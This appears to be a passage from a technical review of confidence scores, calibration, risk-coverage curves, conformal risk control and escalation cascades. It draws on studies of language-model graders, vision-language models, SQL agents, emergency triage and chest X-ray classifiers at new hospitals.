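A prompt that seems harmless can fail this test. Prakash and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to judge 340 captions about spatial relations in pictures, and it got 87.4% right. When they told it to think step by step before every answer, accuracy fell to 76.2%. The prompt spoiled 46 of the 297 right answers, a break rate of 15.5%, and the identity implies that it corrected only 8 of the 43 wrong ones. Accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected all 43.

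A confidence score can help by limiting the intervention to cases with low scores. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the intervention fixes 30% of wrong answers but breaks 15% of right ones. Applying it to every answer lowers accuracy to 74%. But suppose the developer applies it only to the 20 answers with the lowest scores, of which 8 are right. If the two rates are the same in this group, the intervention fixes more answers than it breaks, because most of them are wrong to begin with. The number of right answers in the group rises from 8 to an average of 10.4, which raises overall accuracy to 82.4%.

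### When nobody can name the costs

Some organisations cannot put a price on an error or a review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which they limit the error rate among accepted answers and accept as many as possible within that limit. The share of cases accepted is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

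The table below shows points on the curve for the ten answers used earlier to illustrate ECE and AUROC, which have scores from 0.45 to 0.96. The last two columns total the costs of accepted errors and reviews, assuming the reviewer is always right and charges 1 per case.

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Accuracy on accepted | Total cost if $e = 10$ | Total cost if $e = 3$ |
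|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 60% | 40 | 12 |
| 0.65 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 75% | 22 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 83% | 14 | 7 |
| 0.82 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 80% | 15 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 1 of 3 | 67% | 17 | 10 |
| 0.94 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 100% | 8 | 8 |

If selective risk can be at most 20%, the best choice is to accept scores of 0.75 and above, which covers 60% of the cases. If the system accepted cases in random order, accuracy would average 60% at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses random acceptance as its baseline and compares scores by the coverage each achieves at the same target risk.

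A stricter threshold doesn't always make the accepted answers more accurate. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.90 lowers their accuracy from 83% to 67%, because three right answers drop out while the confident mistake about the cone and the car stays in. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the usual summary, the area under the risk-coverage curve, gives such mistakes too much weight. Its replacement counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, and the area under the new curve is

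$$(1 - \text{AUROC}) \times a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 for the ten answers, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would remove the 0.05, but reducing the 0.08 requires more accurate answers.

The cost columns also show the practical value of calibration. If an error costs 3, Chow's threshold is 0.67. Applied to the original scores, it accepts seven answers, two of them wrong, for a total cost of 9. Isotonic correction, fitted to these same ten answers, lowers the seventh score from 0.70 to 0.50. The same threshold then accepts only six answers, and the total cost falls to 7, the lowest possible with these scores.

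Some error targets require rejecting many cases, however good the score is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share of cases to reject as $(\mu - \alpha)/(1 - \alpha)$ when the model's error rate is $\mu$, the target is $\alpha$ and each error counts as 1. With 40% errors and a target of 10%, rejecting only wrong answers would still mean rejecting a third of all cases. The ten scores in the table meet that target only by rejecting 80%.

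### What a risk guarantee promises

A threshold chosen on past cases can look better than it is, because the sample happened to be easy. Conformal risk control allows for this kind of luck without assuming anything about the shape of the data. In the form that *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, takes from earlier work, the method needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the rule gets stricter. For accepting answers, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The developer marks $n$ past answers and picks the lowest threshold at which

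$$\frac{\text{accepted errors} + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

The extra 1 counts the next case as an accepted wrong answer, which is the worst possible outcome. With 99 marked answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold may accept at most four wrong answers. The theorem then bounds the probability of accepting a wrong answer on the next case at 5%, provided that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution.

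This guarantee is weaker than "95% of accepted answers are right". The 5% is a share of all cases, so if the system accepts only half of them, up to 10% of the accepted answers may be wrong. The developer cannot simply substitute selective risk, because it can rise as the threshold rises, as it did in the table. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so one observed test rate can exceed the target without contradicting the theorem, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) stresses that the guarantee does not ensure that any particular answer is right.

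Other conformal methods give different guarantees. Some return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Li and colleagues describe a method that removes the least certain claims from a response until the rest meets a target for correctness. A buyer comparing two "guaranteed" systems should check whether each guarantee covers answers, sets of answers or single claims.

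All of these guarantees depend on deployment cases resembling the validation cases. Prakash and colleagues state that a threshold carries over if the error rate among answers above it is the same in deployment as in validation. They show that without some such link, the error rate among accepted answers could be arbitrarily high. The error rate can rise even if the model stays the same. Of the 1,000 photographs from earlier that all scored 0.7, 400 were blurred (40% right) and 600 were sharp (90% right). If 800 of the next 1,000 photographs that score 0.7 are blurred, a system that accepts that score will have an error rate of 50% on them instead of 30%.

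*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives an upper bound of $\alpha + d$ on the expected risk in the new setting, where $d$ is the largest amount, over all thresholds, by which the rate of accepted errors in the new setting exceeds the rate in the old one. The bound is useful only to someone who can estimate $d$, which generally requires marked answers from the new setting or an assumption about how far the two settings differ.

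Separate thresholds for easy and hard cases offer some protection when the mix of cases changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold exceeded its risk limit in 31–39% of trials after a shift in difficulty, while separate thresholds stayed at or near the limit. But in another of the paper's comparisons, setting thresholds by subject and difficulty reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%. Separate thresholds also don't protect against changes within a group, such as a new kind of blur.

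### Cut-offs without costs

Many systems use round numbers as thresholds instead. *BreastXAgent* (Turab, Vavekanand and Fatima, 2026) describes a prototype that writes short research reports on breast density from mammograms. A classifier assigns one of four density categories, and its highest probability determines the wording. At 0.85 or above, the system writes a full report. From 0.70 up to 0.85 it adds a phrase such as "moderate confidence", and below 0.70 it adds a disclaimer and avoids detailed visual interpretation.

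Turab and colleagues don't say how much worse an error is than a review at either cut-off, or how often the classifier was right in each band. If the cut-offs were Chow thresholds with a perfect reviewer, 0.85 would mean that an error is about 6.7 times as bad as a review, and 0.70 would mean 3.3 times. But the cut-offs only change the wording and don't send any case to a reviewer. The evaluation checked whether the wording matched the assigned confidence level on 160 mammograms, and the full system passed every time. It would have passed even if the classifier had been right no more often at 0.90 than at 0.60.

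The wording rule could become a decision rule if someone estimated the harm from an overconfident report, measured the classifier's accuracy near each cut-off on new mammograms, and adjusted the cut-offs accordingly. They would not need to know why a mammogram is hard to classify. Chow's threshold, cascades and conformal control don't require knowing the cause either. They need only costs or a risk limit, and a record of how often the model and any alternative to it are right. The cause of an error matters to these rules only if it changes those rates. For example, a reviewer may be able to correct a reversed relation but not read a blurred image. A hospital can learn which cases its reviewers get right by checking their past decisions, without knowing what caused the errors.

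## How well do language models' scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

On text tasks, the same kind of score can separate right answers from wrong ones well in one system and hardly at all in another. Much depends on whether the score varies from answer to answer, whether the developer can access the model's token probabilities, and whether an earlier check has already removed the easily detected errors.

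### Three models grading the same work

The online education provider Khan Academy has a chatbot that asks high-school students to explain their answers to mathematics problems. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested whether small language models could grade these conversations and flag their own likely errors. The test used 2,100 decisions on whether a student had met a grading criterion, from 1,200 conversations about four problems. Three expert annotators judged each decision, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. Each small model gave a verdict with a brief reason, then stated the probability that the verdict was correct, from 0 to 100.

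Burleigh paired each small model with a larger one from the same developer and simulated a cascade, measuring agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). The threshold was the cheapest one that kept the cascade's kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's, or the most accurate one if none came that close.

| Small → large model | Distinct scores | AUROC | ECE | Escalated | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large alone |
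|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4-nano → GPT-5.4 | 36 | 0.757 | 0.073 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0.678 | 0.097 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Claude Haiku's scores were the most useful. Its kappa was 0.831 on the decisions it kept and only 0.211 on the 139 it escalated, so its low scores picked out hard cases. Claude Opus reached 0.471 on those 139, better but still far from reliable.

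GPT-5.4-nano used the widest range of scores, yet the cascade had to escalate almost half of its decisions. Burleigh attributes this to underconfidence, because the model's scores were generally lower than its accuracy. That explanation is doubtful because the threshold came from a search over the ranking of the scores. Raising all the scores would have raised the threshold too and left the same decisions below it. A more likely reason is that GPT-5.4-nano had the largest gap to close and its scores ranked right decisions above wrong ones less reliably than Claude Haiku's did.

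These AUROCs are high for stated confidence. Burleigh cites earlier work in which the AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3, 0.63 for GPT-4, and above 0.7 for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. The tasks were different, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

Burleigh tested sending doubtful grades only to a larger model, although a teacher is the obvious choice in education. The paper does mention older systems that involve people, such as the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which sends essays to human raters when its confidence is low. In some work on short answers, this kind of triage could eliminate serious grading errors on about half of the test data.

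### Scores with too few values

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three different scores, all close to 1. 13% of the model's decisions scored below 0.99, the highest threshold Burleigh tried. A developer who wanted to escalate 20% or 30% of decisions would have had no good way to choose the additional ones.

The few lower scores were still informative. By escalating about an eighth of the decisions, the cascade closed roughly 60% of the gap in kappa between the two Gemini models. Escalating an eighth at random would have closed only about an eighth of the gap. Burleigh treats this cascade as the one that failed because its kappa was 0.026 below the larger model's (95% confidence interval: 0.010 to 0.042 below). But that shortfall could easily be the same size as the Claude cascade's, which was 0.017, with an interval from 0.039 below to 0.005 above.

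Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026) report a similar lack of variety in confidence scores for network fault diagnosis in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*. Their system gives language models captured Wi-Fi traffic as text, collects several draft diagnoses and reconciles them into one. On 104 cases that human experts had also diagnosed, the stated confidence was exactly 0.95 in 74 of them, and accuracy did not rise steadily with confidence.

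Ties like these limit how high AUROC can be. Suppose 80 of the 104 diagnoses were right, close to the 77% accuracy that Henry and colleagues give for their expert-labelled set. Suppose also that the 74 tied cases were about as accurate as the rest, with 57 right and 17 wrong. There are 80 × 24 = 1,920 pairs of one right and one wrong diagnosis, and 57 × 17 = 969 of them are ties, which AUROC counts as half correct. Even if the score ordered every other pair correctly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.75.

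A score that combined the stability of the diagnosis across runs with checks on its cited evidence did better, with accuracy rising steadily as the score rose. But Henry and colleagues had set the score's weights by hand and wanted a firmer basis, so they tried measuring how well the pieces of cited evidence connected to one another. In one set of 200 paired cases, such measures had rank correlations with diagnostic quality of up to 0.67. On 103 expert-labelled captures, however, six connectivity signals mostly reflected how much data there was, and none added anything once the researchers accounted for capture size and simple citation statistics.

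Similar doubts apply to the grading scores. Claude Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when the three annotators agreed and 0.83 when they split two to one. It also tended to be lower on decisions that took the annotators longer, with a rank correlation of −0.43. Burleigh points out that long conversations could lower a model's confidence and slow the annotators down even if the model detected no ambiguity in the student's explanation.

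The scores were also worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones on the 213 decisions where the annotators disagreed. AUROC there was 0.620 for Claude Haiku, 0.595 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.512 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Part of the drop may come from the answer key, since a two-to-one verdict is an unreliable standard of correctness. Burleigh suggests that a criterion with persistently low confidence might need clearer wording, but leaves this for future work.

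### What token probabilities add

Token probabilities vary almost continuously, so two answers rarely get the same score. But according to Burleigh, Anthropic's API does not provide them, and OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. A developer who runs an open model can read its token probabilities and train the model to make them more informative.

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, did this with a method called Self-REF. They added two tokens to a model's vocabulary, one meaning "confident" and the other "unconfident". The model first answered a set of training questions. The researchers put the confident token after each right answer and the unconfident token after each wrong one, then fine-tuned the model on the result. The score for a new answer is

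$$c = \frac{p_{\text{confident}}}{p_{\text{confident}} + p_{\text{unconfident}}}$$

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model might write the same confident token after answers that score 0.55 and 0.99, but a developer can tell them apart by reading the probabilities.

Training a model on its wrong answers could teach it to repeat them. Self-REF avoids this by training on the unconfident token that follows a wrong answer but not on the wording of the answer itself. Cacioli's filter removed such examples altogether.

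Chuang and colleagues tested Self-REF on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and escalated some questions to the larger Llama 3 70B. The four question sets covered general knowledge, science, school mathematics and medical exams. When the same share of questions was escalated, Self-REF consistently gave higher accuracy than four other scores: stated confidence, the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether it was confident, and the token probabilities of the answer with and without fine-tuning. Its advantage over the fine-tuned model's token probabilities suggests that fine-tuning alone did not produce the gain.

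Self-REF was also tested on abstention, with the right option removed from half of the multiple-choice questions in two of the sets. Every remaining option on those questions was wrong, so a good confidence score should have been low for any answer. Self-REF again did better than the other scores, even though its training had included no questions of this kind. This kind of failure is artificial, because in ordinary use a right answer usually exists and the model misses it.

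Access to token probabilities is not enough by itself to separate right answers from wrong ones. Hossen and colleagues used as their score the difference in probability between a small model's two most probable answers, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 give a score of 0.20. They tested three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger ones had 3 to 4 billion.

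The table reports accuracies and gains as ranges across the three families. The AUROC for separating correctable errors from all other questions is an average across the same families.

| Task | Accuracy, small models | Accuracy, large models | AUROC for correctable errors | Gain over random choice when half are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 54–75% | 83–86% | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
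| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 37–49% | 63–74% | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 15–21% | 24–29% | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

Even the better results fell well short of perfect selection. On reading comprehension with the Qwen3 pair, escalating a random half of the questions gave an accuracy of 61.6%, and escalating the half with the lowest margins gave 66.3%. A perfect choice would have given 79.4%. Selecting by margin therefore achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random escalation.

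On knowledge and reasoning questions, the margin was almost useless. Even on the fifth of questions where their margins were highest, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. Both models in a pair failed on about two-thirds of all questions, so the larger model could not correct most of the small model's errors. The larger model corrected the small one on 15% to 18% of questions, but these were no more common among low-margin answers than among the rest. The models and the score calculation were the same as in the other two tasks, so access to token probabilities cannot explain the difference in results.

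With a single threshold for all four languages and a budget that allowed half of all questions to be escalated, escalation rates also differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest rate in five of the nine combinations of task and model family, and its average rate was 44%, compared with 53% for Bangla. When Hossen and colleagues gave every language the same quota, average accuracy rose by 1.35 points in English and fell by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the other three languages. Overall accuracy did not change detectably in seven of the nine combinations. Equal quotas may therefore prevent uneven escalation in a multilingual service with little effect on overall accuracy, although they don't make the final accuracy equal across languages.

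### When there is nothing to gain by routing

A cascade can fail even if its score ranks answers fairly well. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. They tested whether token-probability confidence could be used to decide when a model should answer from memory, usually after fine-tuning on the documents, and when it should first retrieve relevant passages. They set the criteria for success before running the experiments. They used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four open families and computed the score as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

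Across five pairings of a model with a document collection, AUROC for answers from memory ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, which overlaps with the range for the three grading models. ECE, however, ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, mainly because nearly all the answers were wrong but had moderately high token probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had an average score of 0.648 and an accuracy of 7.3%.

Right answers tended to get higher scores, but this was not useful for choosing between memory and retrieval. Among Llama's answers from memory, 1% were right in the lowest-scoring tenth and 24% in the highest-scoring tenth. Retrieval was right on 73% to 85% of the questions, so even the most confident answers from memory were a poor substitute. Depending on the model, only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions had a right answer from memory and a wrong one from retrieval, so a perfect router could have raised accuracy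 by at most half a percentage point over always using retrieval.

Routing failed in this case, but that is not evidence against the score. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers measure the largest possible gain from routing on their own questions before building a router. Their setting was unusually favourable to retrieval because they generated each question from the passage containing its answer. The result may not hold for questions that require several documents or have no answer in the collection.

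The AUROC figures also depend somewhat on the marking rule and the prompt. The main marking rule accepted any answer that contained the reference phrase. Marking answers by word overlap instead lowered the range to 0.55–0.72. Fixing a faulty prompt template lowered Llama's AUROC on scientific documents from 0.65 to 0.60.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence against the score. Lee and colleagues combined the score with two other signals to choose questions for further training, then removed it for the three models that fine-tuning had changed, with three runs each. Including the score brought no detectable benefit in any of the nine runs. For Gemma 2 9B, the selection rule failed both of its criteria with the score and passed both without it.

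### After the easy errors have gone

Many systems check answers before they compute a score, and those checks can remove the errors that the score would have detected. Suppose an agent writes 100 database queries and 40 are wrong. Automatic checks catch 30 of the wrong ones and reject none of the right ones. A score that records only whether a query passed has an AUROC of 0.875 on all 100 queries. Once the agent discards the 30 that failed, accuracy rises from 60% to 86%, but the score's AUROC falls to 0.5 because all 70 remaining queries have the same score.

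Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, describes QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries with a language model of 7 billion parameters. Fixed rules check each query for problems such as missing columns and forbidden joins. After the query runs, more rules check the result for missing filters, a wrong time period or impossible values. The rules rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but on the development data, 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong.

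QueryProof's first confidence score was a hand-weighted combination of what the agent observed during these steps. Since every returned answer had passed the same checks, most got the same score on the development data. Isotonic regression mapped all the scores to a single value.

Lee therefore replaced the score with a logistic regression on features that might still vary, such as the number of joins, query length and the number of repair attempts. Longer queries and those with more joins got lower scores. The regression also included the number of problems the checks found, but gave it no weight because it never varied among returned answers.

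The fitted score did worse than the hand-weighted score it replaced. On the test set, the full system returned 37 answers, 13 of them wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.436 for the fitted score and 0.164 for the hand-weighted one. Ranking the answers at random would average about 0.351, which is the error rate, so the fitted score did slightly worse than chance.

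All 13 wrong answers came from questions that the agent should have declined or asked the user to clarify. Some questions had two reasonable business meanings, and others asked for information that the database did not contain. The score was fitted only on questions with valid answers, where complicated queries were the main source of error, so a short, simple query could get a high score even when the question had no valid answer.

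The comparison covers only 37 answers, those left after the system had used the fitted score to withhold some answers and send others to a larger model. That selection probably removed some of the errors that the fitted score could detect. The hand-weighted score had been nearly constant on the development data but ranked the test answers fairly well, which suggests that a score's usefulness can change with the kinds of error that get past the checks. A developer should therefore measure AUROC on the answers that remain after every earlier check, and repeat the measurement when the checks change.

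### Confidence on dangerous errors

AUROC treats all wrong answers alike, but some errors are much more harmful than others. Emergency department staff use the Emergency Severity Index to assign patients a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested 11 language models on this task, using simulated conversations with patients based on the records of 1,013 real visits. Every model read the same conversations and scored each of the five levels. The highest-scoring level was its answer, and that score was its confidence.

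The researchers defined severe under-triage as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2. Most models that made at least ten such errors were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. A hospital that used these scores to decide which assignments to review first could leave some of the most dangerous errors until last.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two frontier models from mid-2026, showed the opposite pattern and were less confident on severe errors. They were the only proprietary models in the study, and most of the others were open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. The difference could come from size, training or general ability, which the study does not separate.

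Lower average confidence is encouraging but limited evidence. Two groups of answers can have different averages while many of their scores overlap, so the comparison does not show how many severe errors a threshold would catch. The two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, assigned too low an urgency to 37% and 41% of patients respectively, including errors of a single level. These rates do not apply to an ordinary emergency department, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included a large share of urgent cases. The recorded urgency level was also a staff member's decision at the time and may have been wrong.

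A model's highest score is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a model gives two patients the same highest score, 0.60 for level 4. For the first patient, the other 0.40 is on level 3. For the second, 0.10 is on level 3 and 0.30 is on level 2. If the scores are calibrated, the second patient has a 30% chance of needing much faster care. If missing such a patient is 20 times as bad as doing a review, and the reviewer is always right, then by Chow's reasoning a review is worthwhile whenever levels 1 and 2 together have a probability above 0.05. This rule would send only the second patient to a reviewer. It would work only if models put some probability on the urgent levels when they make severe errors, and comparing their highest scores can't show whether they do.

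## Do scores and thresholds hold for images and at new sites?

A confidence score that works on clean test images may fail on darker ones, and a threshold chosen at one hospital may miss most cases of a disease at another. But a large randomised trial in breast screening has shown that routing by a model's score can work, although that score measures the risk of cancer, not the chance that an answer is right.

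### Photographs in poor light

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two open vision-language models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food. Each question offered four dishes to choose from. The study used every photograph clean and with six kinds of damage (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and lost resolution) at three levels each, which gave 3,800 answers in total.

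Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was nearly the same throughout, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and its AUROC was usually close to 0.5. SmolVLM hardly ever produced a stated confidence. Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs each and got a readable number in only one of the 15 attempts.

The average probability of the answer's tokens did much better for Qwen2-VL, with an AUROC of up to 0.99. But the highest figures are weak evidence because the model made few mistakes. Every AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 comes from a condition with only one or two wrong answers in 100, and in three such conditions stated confidence reached 1.00. In five conditions with 7 to 13 errors, which give a fairer comparison, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.96 for token probability and 0.50 to 0.69 for stated confidence. SmolVLM's token probabilities were less reliable, and in several conditions their AUROC was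 indistinguishable from chance.

Both scores failed on the darkest photographs, which had 15% of their original brightness and some added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. Neither score separated correct answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.62. SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 42% and the AUROC of its token probabilities to 0.54. A threshold that accepted most answers on clean photographs would probably accept most answers on these dark ones too.

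Recalibration made the problem worse. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time but gave a confidence of about 0.90, so temperature scaling raised its scores. The fitted temperature of 0.5 doubled the log odds, turning 0.90 into 0.99 and 0.87 into 0.98. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones, where the scores were already far too high. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers, which makes sense because software can measure brightness directly.

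Both models are small, so these results don't show whether a larger model would also repeat one number or stay confident on dark images. The prompt may also have contributed, since the example answer Ferdous gave Qwen2-VL included "Confidence: 85". The test used a single set of food photographs and used software to simulate the damage to them.

### One, three or nine numbers

A larger medical model had a similar problem with single scores. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) asked Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma to sort microscope images of colorectal tissue into nine types. They used 10,004 validation images and 7,180 images from another clinical centre. In separate prompts, they asked for a label with a single confidence score, the three most likely types with their probabilities, and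 the probabilities of all nine types.

To get one score from several probabilities, they computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is low when most of the probability is on one type. If the model gives its top three types probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the remaining 0.1 counts as a fourth outcome and the entropy is 1.09. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.03 give an entropy of 0.43, so a system would accept that answer before the other one.

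The ranking gain in the table is the accuracy among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, minus the overall accuracy. Accepting answers in random order would give an expected gain of zero. The numbers exclude images for which the model gave no usable reply.

| Prompt asks for | Accuracy, validation | Accuracy, second centre | Ranking gain, validation | Ranking gain, second centre |
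|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label and one number | 41% | 35% | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Three types with probabilities | 38% | 42% | 0.049 | 0.134 |
| Probabilities for all nine types | 22% | 27% | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The single number took only four different values, and more than 91% of pairs of answers were tied. With so many ties, AUROC could not rise much above chance, and on the validation images it was 0.50. Sinhal and colleagues suggest that a single number is too limited to convey the model's uncertainty, whereas a list of three allows some probability to be assigned to the alternatives.

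The nine-number prompt lowered accuracy because it ended with a sentence forbidding commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer, not because it asked for nine numbers. In tests on 1,800 images from each centre, removing that sentence raised accuracy by 19 points at both centres, making it statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the three-number prompt. With the sentence in place, the model assigned about four-fifths of the validation images in this test to a single tissue type.

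Developers often add such a sentence so that software can read the output, and its effect on accuracy is worth measuring. The effect may vary a lot between models. Compared with the three-number prompt, the original nine-number prompt lowered accuracy by about 21 points on MedGemma and by 2 to 5 points on three other vision-language models.

The three-number score also worked much better at the second centre, where it achieved 39% of the possible improvement over random order, compared with 14% on the validation images. The entropy of the token probabilities at the start of the same replies achieved 51% and 50%, respectively. Sinhal and colleagues could not explain why only the three-number score changed. A hospital that can read the token probabilities should prefer their entropy to the three-number score, at least for this model.

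The dataset's makers standardised the colours of all the images, so the difference between real hospitals could be larger. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because several images can come from one patient and the data don't identify patients. On Gemma 3, a related general-purpose model, the three-number score was not detectably better than random order.

### A chest X-ray classifier at other hospitals

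In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tuned a threshold for each finding on NIH X-rays, then applied the same thresholds to new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions in the test, covering up to 12 findings per X-ray.

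The classifiers' rankings transferred much better than their thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network still tended to score X-rays with oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) above those without it, with an AUROC of 0.83. But the share of oedema cases above the threshold fell from 42% at the NIH to 0.8%, or one case in 121. The share rose for some other findings. The vision transformer, for example, detected 50% of cases of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) at the NIH and 70% at Stanford.

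Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged were false alarms, depending on the classifier and site. Chapagai and colleagues compared three signals that might identify them without a radiologist's label:

- The margin is the distance between the classifier's score and the threshold, measured in log odds. A score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.50 gives a margin of 1.39.
- Disagreement is the difference between the scores for an X-ray and its mirror image. Scores of 0.80 and 0.65 give a disagreement of 0.15.
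- Saliency maps highlight the parts of the image that contributed to the classifier's output. The researchers divided the share of the highlighting that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlighting, the result is 1.5.

The saliency measure tests the common intuition that a flag is suspicious if the classifier relied on something outside the chest. The table gives the AUROC for separating the convolutional network's right flags from its wrong ones. The last row shows the effect of adding saliency to an error detector, fitted at the NIH, that combined the margin and mirror-image disagreement.

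| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Saliency inside the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change in AUROC from adding saliency | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The margin was the best single signal in five of the six classifier-site pairs. The exception was the convolutional network at Stanford, where disagreement was best, with an AUROC of 0.616. For the vision transformer, saliency had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, and adding it to the other signals raised AUROC by at most 0.005. The confidence intervals excluded a gain from saliency above 0.011 for either classifier at any site.

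Saliency made the detector worse in Hanoi because its relation to errors had reversed. At the NIH, flags with more highlighting inside the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjustment for the other signals, so the detector treated such highlighting as a sign of error. In Hanoi, these flags were more likely to be right. Refitting the detector with local labels still didn't clearly improve its detection of wrong flags. For findings that the classifiers had missed, refitting raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four pairings outside the NIH, but the researchers added this analysis after their planned tests.

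A false alarm can rest on a misleading pattern inside the chest, so the highlighting may look perfectly reasonable. For the convolutional network there is also a mathematical limit. If $M(u,v)$ is the full map's value at each of $N$ positions, including negative values, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = N(z - b)$$

where $z$ is the logit for the finding and $b$ is a constant. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it redistributes the evidence already in the score and does not provide an independent second opinion.

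Saliency maps, which are often presented as explanations, did not help to detect false alarms here. The researchers tested only one way of summarising a map, and others might do better. They also did not test whether radiologists could use the maps to catch mistakes. The margin was at least useful for selecting flags. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered the convolutional network's false alarms in Hanoi from 57% of flags to 42%, compared with 50% when half were selected by saliency.

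### The same threshold with different patients

Even if a classifier flags the same share of sick patients and the same share of healthy patients at two hospitals, its error rate above a fixed threshold will differ if one hospital has a higher proportion of sick patients. The table below shows this for a made-up classifier that flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it.

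| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Right flags | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 95 |
| Error rate above the threshold | 33% | 70% |
| Cases missed below the threshold | 40 of 760 (5%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |

The error rate above the threshold more than doubles at Hospital B, while the error rate below it falls. If patients with the disease and patients without it each get the same range of scores as before, AUROC does not change, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would miss the problem.

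If only the share of sick patients has changed, the developer can correct a calibrated risk score by multiplying each patient's odds of disease by 0.21, which is the background odds at Hospital B (50/950) divided by those at Hospital A (200/800). A score that means a 50% risk at Hospital A means a risk of about 17% at Hospital B. To flag only patients with at least a 50% risk, Hospital B must raise the threshold on the original scale from 0.50 to 0.83.

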